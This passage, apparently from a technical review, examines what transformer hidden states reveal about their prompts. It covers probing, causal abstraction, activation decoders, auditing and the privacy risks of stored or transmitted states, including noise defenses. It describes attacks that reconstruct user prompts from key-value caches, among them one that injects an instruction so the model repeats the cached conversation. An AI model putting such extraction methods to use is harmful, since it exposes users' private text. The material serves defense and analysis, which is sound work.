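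When every prompt produces a different hidden state, the hidden states do not compress the prompt in Shannon's sense, at least in exact arithmetic. An estimate of their information about the full prompt can be lower than the prompt's entropy only if the estimation method treats nearby states as equal, adds noise, limits the decoder or has a statistical error. The claim that models compress their prompts therefore has to mean that small disturbances can erase some details or that a limited decoder cannot read them.

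Different prompts almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities, so a representation that reproduces a model's predictions exactly must contain enough information to identify the prompt. A detail of the prompt can be irrelevant to prediction only in the sense that it changes the predictions by less than some tolerance, and how much a model can compress its input depends on that tolerance.

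The quick-brown-fox test by Nikolaou and colleagues gives a small indication of what models retain. The prompts' final states stayed clearly apart, although a representation that kept only what was needed to predict the next word, "dog", could have merged them all. Models may still keep only what helps predict longer continuations, because the earlier passage can affect the text after "dog". The test also doesn't show how fragile the differences between states are, because the distances were not normalized.

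A link between measured compression and benchmark results could be useful even if no Shannon information disappears, just as the binned measurements of tanh networks tracked clustering. But a correlation across models does not show that compression causes better performance, and the earlier experiments on small networks found no such causal link. A convincing test would vary the resolution of the measurement and check whether the models' ranking stays the same. It would also show that specific details of the prompt, such as the exact wording of a paraphrased sentence, become unreadable or fragile during training while the details that matter for prediction do not.

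## What follows for probes, causal analysis and activation decoders

Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe or an inversion method fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct, with some exceptions. They also call injectivity "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses", but it does not make a successful probe or causal analysis more trustworthy, and it can make success less informative.

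### Failed probes

Suppose a linear probe receives the last-token state and predicts no better than chance whether the prompt mentions an even number of people. In exact arithmetic, the state determines the prompt, which determines the answer, so the probe must have failed because it was too simple or because training did not find the right function.

A hidden state can lack the information a probe is trained to detect. A probe on the state at the third token cannot detect the fourth, because causal attention makes that state depend only on the first three tokens. Nor can a probe detect facts that the prompt doesn't determine. If an honest person and a liar type exactly the same words, the model computes the same states for both. In very long prompts, rounding can also remove information from the last-token state.

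A failed probe can still be evidence that probes of its kind cannot read the property, even though some stronger decoder could.

### Successful probes

If the state determines the prompt, a strong enough probe can compute any function of the prompt from it. For example, a probe containing an inverter and a translation program could produce a French translation from the states of a model that had never processed French, but the probe would be doing the translating. Hewitt and Liang warned in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that an expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that almost every decoder-only transformer provides such an encoding, even before training.

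Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. No grammatical rule predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

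| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gains only 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task, but it memorizes random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units makes the probe much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Weight decay and smaller training sets also increase selectivity on this task, but dropout, the most popular method for limiting probes, does not reliably do so.

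Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). These figures imply that accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection, questioning the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A prompt-based probing method reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. Injectivity supports the objection because it implies that the states determine the word, which in turn determines its random tag, so the states contain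 full information about the tag. Control tasks are useful for measuring how easily a type of probe can learn arbitrary functions of the states, but they don't separate information in the states from information in the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. It counts the bits required to send the labels to someone who already has the states, including the bits needed to learn or describe the probe. A probe that memorizes thousands of random tags requires more bits than one that applies a simple rule.

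The right control depends on what else could explain a probe's score. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the correct answer when researchers insert it into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied in the main text have a higher AUROC than this control, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The average difference is 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

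Even a highly selective probe does not show that the model uses the property. Testing that requires changing the state and observing the output.

### How causal analysis compares a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues applied it to sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it outputs the other person's name.

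To look for this variable in a network, the researchers use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns a hidden state into an equally long list of numbers. They reserve some of these numbers for the variable. They then perform an interchange intervention with a second sentence, for example one in which Tom and Ana find a book and Tom gives it away:

1. Run the network on both sentences up to the chosen layer and apply φ to both states.
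2. In the list for the Juana sentence, replace the reserved numbers with those from the Tom sentence.
3. Apply the inverse of φ and let the network finish its run on the Juana sentence.

In the Tom sentence, the first person gives. If the algorithm receives this value while processing the Juana sentence, its output changes from "Juana" to "Kristi". The network passes the test if its output changes the same way. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that the network passes. The researchers train φ by gradient descent to make the two outputs match, then measure the accuracy on new sentences.

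### Why unrestricted maps prove too much

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm that does the same task as a network, some φ makes the two agree perfectly. The proof assumes that the inputs are countable, that every layer is injective and can lead to every output, and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's structure.

Injectivity lets φ identify the input from the hidden state. For the Juana sentence, φ can put "second person gives" into the reserved numbers and a code for the whole sentence into the rest. After the swap, the list combines "first person gives" with the code for the Juana sentence. The inverse of φ can map this combination to any state that makes the network output "Kristi". Every combination can have its own state, because all states close enough to one that clearly favors "Kristi" also produce "Kristi".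 The test can therefore succeed even if the network never computes who gives, because φ computes it and the network only turns the resulting state into a word.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend injectivity to trained transformers, which strengthens an assumption that makes unrestricted causal analysis uninformative. Their theorem covers only states that prompts produce, and an intervention generally creates a state that no prompt produces. Injectivity therefore does not guarantee how the network will behave after an intervention.

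*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes a similar point about another property of transformers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but later MLPs and normalization steps respond nonlinearly, so adding a vector at one layer does not simply add it to the states of later layers. Some researchers treat the additive structure as a reason to trust methods that add vectors to hidden states. The note argues that such methods must be justified by their empirical results, and the same standard applies to methods that rely on injectivity.

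### Perfect scores on untrained models

The proof assumes that the network can perform the task, but Sutter and colleagues also found close matches with networks that could not. They used reversible neural networks as alignment maps. In one task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors were either both equal or both unequal. With the most complex map, interchange-intervention accuracy was over 80% even when the small network had random weights.

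For the sentences about giving, they tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The complex maps reached 100% on randomly initialized models of every size. They also worked well on the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, even though those models cannot do the task. They also checked five versions of the 410-million-parameter model with different random seeds and found perfect alignments in most cases, but none for one seed, probably because the map did not train well.

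A match that exists in theory can be hard to find. For the vector task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that stores the first vector itself, and agreement stayed at around 50%. On its own training examples, the map did not exceed 55% when there were 1.28 million of them, but it reached over 99% when there were only 1,000. They concluded that the map was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

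One reply is to restrict φ to linear functions. When Sutter and colleagues did so, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model rose at about the same time as the model learned the task and approached 100% only after full training, as expected if the test measured something the model had learned. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained large language model was known at the time to store a causal variable nonlinearly. However, researchers had mostly searched with linear maps, which would miss such cases.

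A linear map can also find false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in the algorithm. In one case, the grammatical number of a verb appeared to depend on the gender of the subject. The problem arose with maps that combine a rotation with a more general linear function. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but in tasks that required more flexible maps, they failed to find meaningful representations. (The linear maps of Sutter and colleagues were orthogonal matrices, which are rotations that may include a reflection.)

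Another reply is to test whether φ generalizes. In the main experiment with Pythia, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names, they found no alignment for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the complex map still reached 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well. (The paper's main discussion describes the maps as failing to generalize, without mentioning that this happened only with the random model.)

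The perfect scores on random models therefore depended on familiar names, and a test with new names can expose such matches. But a map that generalizes to new names could still have learned part of the algorithm, especially if it is a large network trained on a million interventions. The result would be more convincing if it also held with a simple map, and if maps trained and tested the same way on untrained models failed.

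### Activation decoders that only read the prompt

An activation decoder is a model trained to describe in words what another model's hidden states contain. A common version also takes a question as input. Because the hidden states identify the prompt, the decoder might reconstruct the prompt and answer from its text, without learning anything about how the other model processed it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a person named Alice. A target model processes text about her, and a researcher asks the decoder which country she comes from. The decoder might read the target's representation of her country from the hidden states, or it might identify only her name and supply the country from facts stored in its own weights. If both models have learned the same facts, the answers will be identical.

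To test whether the text is sufficient, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a prompt from the target model's hidden states. They then gave the reconstructed text and a question to an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model, which had no access to the states, and compared its answers with those of LIT, a decoder that receives the states at all positions of a layer. On questions about six topics, including currencies, foods and athletes, both methods averaged 64% correct, the same as Llama with the original text.

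The reconstructed text scored lower than LIT on some topics, with 58% correct compared with 66% for athletes' positions, and 76% compared with 84% for their sports. The experiment shows that a decoder could get most of its score from the text, but not that LIT works this way. Reconstruction from a single state was much less accurate, as in the inversion experiments described earlier.

Some decoders are designed to recover the input from a hidden state. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes one that, like *Rep2Text*, writes text from a single last-token state. This decoder receives no question, so a question's wording cannot suggest what to find.

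Li and colleagues also used invented people to separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's. They trained target models on biographies and asked the decoder about the people in them. LIT named the right country for 72% of people when nationalities fitted the names. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among people before training the target, accuracy fell to 3%, and the decoder's answers matched the original pairings better than the ones the target had learned. With invented names and attributes, accuracy fell to zero.

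In the reverse test, where only the decoder had learned the invented facts, LIT answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. These answers could not have come from what the target had learned. Some may have been correct by chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

### Content that is not in the text

Decoders may still find content that the model computed but that isn't in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of the country where the Louvre is located?" To answer "Paris", a model might first determine that the country is France. If a decoder outputs "France", it has named this intermediate result.

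This alone does not show that the decoder read the conclusion from the state. Once the model's weights are fixed, every intermediate result is a function of the prompt. A decoder that reconstructs the question can therefore compute "France" itself, even from a layer where the target model has not yet computed it.

A better test keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test on three versions of each base model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. A decoder trained only on the base model received the three versions' states for the same user message and gave three different answers. Nearly all the answers that a judge rated as relevant named the secret word. Since the text was identical, reconstructing it could not explain the differences.

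This is strong evidence that decoders can read something besides the prompt. The secret word may have been easier to find than facts about invented people because fine-tuning had made it relevant to every answer. The experiment does not show that decoders describe ordinary reasoning correctly. For the Louvre question, a researcher could check whether "France" appears only from a certain layer onward, then replace the part of the state that corresponds to France with one for Italy and see whether the answer changes to "Rome".

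### Auditing a model from stored activations

Exact recovery is useful to an auditor who has a model's hidden states but not the text. Suppose a company deletes its chatbot's conversations but keeps the states at every position of one layer. With the model's weights, an auditor could use SipIt to recover the prompts, including any hidden instruction that told the chatbot to favor the company's products. If the stored states cover the tokens the model generated, the auditor could also recover its answers and any reasoning it wrote out. If the company kept only last-token states, the auditor can't run SipIt but can check whether a prompt the company supplies produces the same states.

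If someone steered the model by adding a vector to its hidden states, the unmodified model will generally not reproduce those states from any prompt. An auditor could tell from the mismatch that something was different, but not whether the cause was steering, different weights or numerical error.

Exact recovery differs in this respect from Hu and colleagues' search for hidden instructions, which works from a model's generated data. They also tested their method on data from models they had steered with an added vector instead of an instruction. It sometimes found prompts that expressed the resulting preference, though less reliably than for models with an instruction. These prompts described the models' behavior, but the models had never received them.

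The recovered text also provides a control for activation decoders. The auditor can give the text to another language model and check whether the decoder's description adds anything to what that model infers. If the decoder describes the chatbot as suspecting a customer of fraud, and the other model reaches the same conclusion from the conversation alone, the description is weak evidence about what the chatbot computed.

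A recovered prompt does not show which parts of it influenced the model. Suppose the prompt contains a loan applicant's income and postcode, and the model recommended rejection. To find out whether the postcode mattered, an auditor has to change it, run the model again and compare the recommendations. Even the model's written reasoning may omit something that affected the recommendation. Recovery also works on an untrained transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing about loans.

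## Privacy of stored and transmitted hidden states

An auditor can recover a prompt from stored hidden states, and so can a thief or a server that receives the states. Exact recovery requires the states at every position of a known layer, the model's weights up to that layer, and enough numerical precision to distinguish the correct token from the others.

Nikolaou and colleagues name three ways an attacker might obtain hidden states: a leaked key-value cache, an inference pipeline that several parties share, and an API that returns intermediate representations. Słowikowski and Majewski mention devices that run the first layers of a model and send the result to a server, and search systems that store representations of confidential documents. The table also includes logs and research datasets.

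| Data | Who has the weights | Positions available | Is exact recovery feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache of an open model | Everyone | All, unless the operator drops some | Yes |
| Key-value cache of a proprietary model | The operator | All, unless the operator drops some | Yes, for anyone who also has the weights |
| States sent from a device to a server | Everyone, if the model is open | All | Yes, unless the device's layers are secret |
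| Activation logs | The operator | Depends on the log | Yes, if the log is complete |
| Shared activation datasets | Usually everyone | Often a random sample | Yes, if the sequences are complete |
| One vector per document | Varies | One | Only sometimes, with a trained inverter |

Ordinary 16-bit precision is little protection, since the matching attack of Thomas and colleagues succeeded despite small numerical differences between runs.

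### Key-value caches

When a model generates text, attention uses two vectors from every earlier position, a key and a value. The key determines how much attention the position receives, and attention averages the values. The program stores these vectors in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Services may also keep caches between requests, because many requests begin with the same long text.

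In Llama-3.1-8B, each token's key and value contain 1,024 numbers each per layer. With 32 layers and 16-bit numbers, the key-value cache takes up about 131,000 bytes per token. A 1,000-token prompt therefore takes up about 131 MB in the cache, while its text fits into a few kilobytes.

The cache stores keys and values, which the model computes from the hidden state that enters each layer at each position. An attacker can therefore run the same token-by-token search as SipIt, comparing keys and values instead of hidden states. The injectivity theorem covers only hidden states, but its proof method should extend to keys and values.

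In the first layer of a Llama model, the value vector at each position depends only on the token there, because the layer's input is that token's embedding. An attacker with the weights can therefore compute the value vectors of all 128,000 tokens in advance, store them in about 260 MB, and look up each position separately instead of searching sequentially. If the value vector for one position is missing, only that token stays hidden.

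*Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can reconstruct user inputs from key-value caches in practice. Its inversion attack works backwards from the cached vectors through the model's projection matrices. Its collision attack compares the cached vectors with those of candidate tokens, much like the attack of Thomas and colleagues. A third attack gets the model to repeat the cached conversation by adding an instruction to it, so the attacker doesn't have to decode any vectors.

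As a defense, Luo and colleagues propose KV-Cloak, which transforms the cache with secret, reversible matrix operations. They report that it reduces reconstructions to the level of random noise, with almost no loss of accuracy. The operator can reverse the operations, so the model loses no information, but the protection depends on keeping the matrices secret. Such schemes need careful examination, since shuffled states also seemed safe until Thomas and colleagues recovered prompts from them.

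Operators often shrink caches to save memory, which makes recovery harder but does not reliably prevent it. Some methods store keys and values at 2 bits per number. At that precision, a value vector in Llama-3.1-8B still has 2,048 bits, while 17 bits are enough to identify a token. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can also round the candidates' vectors the same way. Other methods delete entries that receive little attention. If an operator deletes a position from every layer, the attacker has to test tokens in pairs, as with a missing hidden state, although testing likely pairs first would shorten the search.

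### Split inference, logs and datasets

In split inference, a device runs the first layers and a server runs the rest. The user's text never leaves the device, but the server receives the hidden states at all positions, because attention in the server's layers uses every earlier position. If the model is open, the server can also obtain the weights of the device's layers. Testing a candidate input takes little compute because it requires running only the device's few layers.

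A company could keep the device's layers secret, for instance by fine-tuning them separately for each customer. The server would then lack the weights that SipIt needs. But if the server could run the device's software on chosen texts, it could collect pairs of texts and hidden states and train an inverter on them.

Operators log activations to monitor a model or investigate failures. They have the weights, so a complete log of one layer is equivalent to a log of the conversations. A log that keeps only the last-token state of each conversation is much safer, although someone with a list of likely prompts can still test each one against the log.

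Researchers share activation datasets to study how models work. These datasets usually come from public text, so recovering it does less harm than recovering private conversations would. If a dataset includes the hidden state at every position, shuffling the rows is weak protection. Keeping only one position in a hundred is more effective, because an attacker must then guess about a hundred tokens before checking them.

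Some APIs return next-token probabilities instead of hidden states. Nazir and colleagues showed that these probabilities determine the normalized last-token state of the final layer. Users already know what they typed, so the main risk is to instructions a developer has placed before it. If an API returned full probabilities at every position of those instructions, an attacker could search for them token by token, comparing the probabilities for each candidate with those returned.

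Słowikowski and Majewski also discuss federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by sending gradients instead of their data. The injectivity theorem does not cover gradients, but other researchers have reconstructed training text from them with separate methods.

### Whether hidden states are personal data

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores, caches or transmits hidden states is in effect handling the user's verbatim text. They conclude that hidden states should be subject to the same data-protection obligations as the prompt.

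In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded that a language model's weights contain no personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues cited this as an opposing view in the first version of their article, from October 2025. They replied that user inputs remain fully recoverable during inference, so there is no "free privacy" once data enters a transformer.

The commissioner's claim was about the training data and the weights, so that reply did not address it. Answering a prompt doesn't change the weights, and the resulting hidden states are not part of the model. Recovering a prompt from its hidden states is therefore not evidence about whether anyone can recover training data from the weights. The Hamburg paper also accepts that people can request access to, or erasure of, personal data in an AI system's input and output.

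In the final version, Nikolaou and colleagues corrected this, stating that the Hamburg analysis concerns training data in model weights and does not address hidden states computed during inference. They also removed the remark about free privacy and added the explicit demand for equal obligations.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a less categorical position on weights than Hamburg did. Under its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, authorities cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. The opinion concerns models and does not settle the status of hidden states either.

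Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are personal if they relate to someone who can be identified by any means that the holder or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A proof that a hidden state determines the prompt is therefore not enough to make the state personal data if nobody has a practical way to recover the prompt. But recovery does not have to be exact, because an inverter that gets half the words wrong can still disclose personal data such as a patient's name and diagnosis.

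In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of these comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing names with codes that only the agency could link to people. The Court held that such data are not necessarily personal for every recipient, because their status depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. For the agency, however, the comments remained personal data, and its duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on its own position when it collected the comments.

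Under this reasoning, it would matter whether the holder of hidden states has access to the model. An operator that runs a model and keeps complete caches has everything it needs to recover the text. If the prompt contains personal data, the cache almost certainly does too, and deleting only the prompt would not erase those data. A storage company that holds the caches but not the weights of a secret model might not be able to identify anyone. If the model were open, the company could download the weights and recover a short prompt within minutes, so it would be hard to argue that this is not a means it is reasonably likely to use.

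The status of a single last-token state is less clear, because its holder can test a list of candidate prompts but has no known efficient way to recover the exact prompt without such a list. The technical evidence therefore supports the demand for equal obligations when the holder of a complete cache also has the model's weights, but it does not support extending that demand to every hidden state regardless of who holds it.

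The GDPR's definition of personal data may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a test that depends on who holds the data. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised legislators against this change.

### Adding noise to a hidden state

Encryption protects stored states from thieves, and early deletion limits how much they can steal. Neither protects the states from a server that has to compute with them. Adding random noise to the states before sending them may help. In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Bell studied how much privacy such noise can provide before it ruins the model's predictions.

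The main experiments add Gaussian noise to a single last-token state h inside the model. The recipient gets h + ξ, where ξ has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which specifies how strong the noise is in each direction. For small noise, the expected cost is approximately

cost = ½ tr(FΣ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions with and without noise measures how much the noise changes the predictions, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, this divergence is ½σ² tr(F), where F is the Fisher information matrix and tr(F) is the sum of its diagonal entries. F measures how strongly a small change to the hidden state in each direction affects the predictions.

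The attacker ranks a list of candidate texts by the distance of their states from the noisy state. As in the token-by-token search, a wrong candidate ranks above the true one only if the component of the noise pointing from the true candidate's state toward the wrong one's exceeds half the distance between them.

For the middle layer of Mistral-7B, Bell reports a trace of 8.49 and a typical distance of 5.13 from a state to its nearest neighbor among 500 texts. These two numbers show how isotropic noise, which is equally strong in all directions, affects the model's predictions and the attacker.

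| Noise σ | Cost by the formula | Chance that the neighbor overtakes the true text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 nats | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 1.1 nats | about 1 in 7 million |
| 1.0 | 4.2 nats | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 9.6 nats | 4.4% |

Noise in all 4,096 directions degrades the model's predictions, but only noise in the direction of the neighbor can make the attacker choose that neighbor. As noise increases, the predictions therefore deteriorate long before the attacker starts making mistakes. The formula is only an approximation. At σ = 0.1, Bell measured a median degradation of 0.119 nats, almost three times the value the formula gives.

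### Noise that an informed attacker can remove

It seems better to add noise in the directions that confuse the attacker most and harm predictions least. Bell calculated 128 directions for Mistral-7B in which the states of different texts differ a lot but the predictions are relatively insensitive. When noise in these directions degraded predictions by about 7 nats, an attacker who used ordinary distances and 500 candidates identified 7% of the texts. With other types of noise that degraded predictions equally, the attacker identified 93% to 95%, which is the source of the 13-fold gain mentioned in the abstract.

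The gain would have been of limited use even if it had survived a better attack. A divergence of 7.05 nats means that the noisy model gives the tokens the original model would choose about 1,150 times less probability, in the geometric mean, than the original model does. Bell describes a smaller divergence of 5.29 nats, from a different intervention, as enough to essentially randomize the prediction.

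The gain disappeared when the attacker knew the covariance of the noise. Suppose a state has two entries and the defender adds strong noise only to the first. The true text has the state (0, 0), another candidate has (3, 1), and the attacker observes (4, 0). The wrong candidate is closer in ordinary distance, at 1.4 compared with 4. But an attacker who knows that the second entry has no noise can compare that entry alone, and only (0, 0) matches.

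In general, the informed attacker uses the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared difference in each direction by the variance of the noise there:

(h̃ − h_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̃ − h_c).

Here h̃ is the noisy state and h_c is the state of a candidate. If Σ has no inverse because some directions contain no noise, the attacker can compare the states in those directions alone. Using this attack, the attacker identified 100% of the texts at every level of the 128-direction noise.

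The defender can add a little noise in all the remaining directions, but Bell proves that the attacker's error rate falls exponentially as this extra noise gets weaker. To protect the tested texts, the extra noise would have to be about as strong as the average noise elsewhere. The noise would then be nearly isotropic, so the defender would lose the advantage of choosing special directions.

### A lower bound for all Gaussian noise

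Bell also proves a limit for every Gaussian noise that affects all directions. Let K be the largest cost that the defender accepts, as measured by ½ tr(FΣ). Consider all differences Δ between two states that satisfy ΔᵀFΔ ≤ ρ², where a small ρ means that the difference has little effect on predictions. Among them, there is always one with

ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ ≥ ρ²d/(2K).

The left side is the squared distance between the two states, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

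After each of the d directions is rescaled by its effect on predictions, the budget limits the total noise variance to 2K, so at least one direction has a variance of at most 2K/d. Two states that differ by ρ in that direction have a squared distance of at least dρ²/(2K), which is the bound.

For Mistral's width of 4,096, with ρ = 1 and K = 1 nat, the bound is 2,048, so the two states are at least √2048 ≈ 45 standard deviations apart. An attacker who knows the noise distribution and must choose between them errs with probability at most e⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹¹¹. For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768, the distance is still about 20 standard deviations. The defender would need K = 512 nats to reduce the distance in Mistral to two standard deviations, where the attacker could err about 16% of the time. The formula behind the bound assumes small noise, so it is not valid at that level.

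The bound shows that some difference between states always remains easy to detect, but it may be one that no two real prompts produce. Bell acknowledges that the theorem covers a larger set of differences than prompts produce and cannot by itself explain the experimental results. The theorem rules out protecting all possible differences with little loss, but it leaves open whether noise could protect the prompts people actually write.

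### None of 1,536 settings worked

Bell tested 1,536 combinations of model, layer, noise type and noise level on real text. They covered 32 layers in five models: GPT-2 Small, Phi-2, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-R1-14B. The attacker had 50,000 candidates, and Bell judged each combination by how it did against the strongest of several attacks.

A setting had moderate utility if the model's most probable next token stayed the same at least half the time. It had moderate privacy if the attacker identified at most half of the texts. None of the 1,536 settings met both conditions, even when Bell lowered the utility requirement from 50% to 20%. At 10%, three settings qualified, all in early layers of GPT-2 Small. Bell calls this gap an "empty middle" in the abstract.

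This is strong evidence against the tested kinds of noise, because the thresholds are lenient. A defense could meet them while changing half of the next tokens and exposing half of the texts, which would leave the service barely usable and barely private. However, the attacker's list always contained the true text. The inversion experiments showed that a real attacker without such a list would do much worse from one last-token state.

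For the three largest models, which account for half of the 32 layers, Bell estimated sensitivity to noise from only 200 texts, although the states have at least 4,096 dimensions. In a separate check, the 128 most sensitive directions from one set of 200 texts accounted for about 99% of the sensitivity in that set, but only 5% to 7% in another. Noise based on these estimates may therefore have been poorly distributed across directions. Poor estimates can't fully explain why no setting had both moderate utility and moderate privacy, because this was also true of GPT-2 Small and Phi-2.

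The experiments also do not cover a full key-value cache, which contains data from every layer. If each layer has independent noise, the layers' squared distances add up. With 32 equally informative layers, the attacker's effective distance would be √32 (about 5.7) times as large as with one layer. Sending the same state repeatedly with fresh noise helps the attacker in the same way, because the attacker can average the copies to reduce the noise.

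### The cost of stopping a sequence inverter

Bell recommends one type of noise as a default. It treats each entry of the state separately and gives less sensitive entries more noise. The variance for entry i is

sᵢ = 2K / (d Fᵢᵢ),

where Fᵢᵢ is the sensitivity of the predictions to that entry. For example, suppose a state has two entries with sensitivities of 1 and 0.01, and the budget is K = 1 nat. The entries then receive variances of 1 and 100, and each contributes half a nat to the cost. Among all methods that add independent noise to each entry, this diagonal noise gives the best guarantee against the worst-case difference, provided that F is also treated as diagonal.

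Bell tested it on 500 texts against an inverter that received GPT-2 Small's middle-layer states at all 32 positions. Each defense had its own inverter, trained on states with that kind of noise.

| Defense | Texts recovered exactly | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| Isotropic noise, σ = 5 | 22.6% | 95.3% |
| Diagonal noise, σ = 5 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

The drop from 94% to 0% looks impressive, but the noise was extremely strong. For diagonal noise, σ² = 2K/d, so σ = 5 corresponds to a cost of

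K = σ²d/2 = 25 × 768 / 2 = 9,600 nats per state.

The formula applies only to small noise, so this number doesn't measure how much the tested noise degrades the model's predictions. Replacing a prediction with equal probabilities for all 50,257 tokens would degrade it by at most 10.8 nats. A limit of one nat would correspond to σ of about 0.05, a hundredth of the tested value. The experiment shows that enough noise stops the inverter, but not that diagonal noise protects text while the model remains useful.

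The comparison with isotropic noise is also uneven, because the same σ means different amounts of noise for the two methods. At σ = 5 in Mistral-7B, the formula gives 106 nats for isotropic noise and 51,200 nats for diagonal noise.

Bell made a fairer comparison in another experiment, which tested methods ranging from isotropic to diagonal noise at budgets of 0.3 to 7 nats. On the states of similar prompts, methods closer to diagonal noise gave better worst-case protection at 27 of the 32 layers, but exactly diagonal noise was best at only one layer. When the attacker ranked 50,000 candidates, isotropic or nearly isotropic noise often kept the attacker's success rate lowest on Mistral and the 14-billion-parameter models. The evidence for using diagonal noise as a general default is therefore weak.

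### Redesigning the model

If noise fails because predictions depend on too many directions, a model could make its predictions depend on only a few. Bell built such a model, the split-memory transformer, which divides each hidden state of 768 numbers into a trunk of 64 or 128 numbers and a memory that holds the rest. It computes next-token probabilities from the trunk alone. The trunk freely influences the memory, but the memory can influence the trunk only through a gate that starts at 0.01. The defender can then add strong noise to the memory with little effect on the predictions.

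To measure the benefit of shaping the noise, Bell divides the attacker's average squared distance under isotropic noise, in units of the noise, by its value under the best-shaped noise that degrades the model equally. A ratio of 20 means that shaping the noise makes this quantity 20 times smaller. The models had about 90 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia text for 20,000 steps. Loss is the average number of nats per token, and lower is better.

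| Model | Benefit of shaping the noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT | 1.1 to 1.3 | 4.23 |
| Split memory, trunk of 128 | 7.3 to 11.7 | 5.80 |
| Split memory, trunk of 64 | 20.7 to 32.7 | 6.08 |

The highest ratio among the five existing models was 9.3. The split-memory model also combined moderate utility with moderate privacy, which none of those models did at any noise setting.

The model with the 64-number trunk is a much worse language model than the ordinary GPT. Its loss is 1.85 nats higher, which means it gives the correct next token about 6.4 times less probability, in the geometric mean. The utility criterion does not include this increase because it compares a model's predictions with and without noise, so a weak model can score well as long as the noise doesn't change its predictions much.

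The narrow trunk probably explains much of the loss, because nearly everything the model uses for prediction passes through 64 or 128 numbers. The trunk also limits the privacy the design can offer, because it has to stay fairly accurate for the model to predict well, and different prompts almost surely lead to different predictions. An attacker can therefore ignore the memory and try to recover the prompt from the trunk. Noise protects the prompt only to the extent that different texts produce similar trunk values.

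In further tests on models with 30 million to 1 billion parameters, the benefit remained 6 to 24 times that of an ordinary GPT trained on the same number of tokens. The loss penalty ranged from 1.18 to 2.15 nats and grew with model size. Results also varied between training runs, with three random seeds at 90 million parameters giving ratios of 9.9, 16.5 and 32.4. Bell attributes the penalty to this particular design and does not present it as a lower limit for others.

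Another approach keeps the existing model and sends a short, noisy summary of the hidden state, trained to preserve the predictions. If the summary has r numbers, the information it can reveal about the prompt is at most

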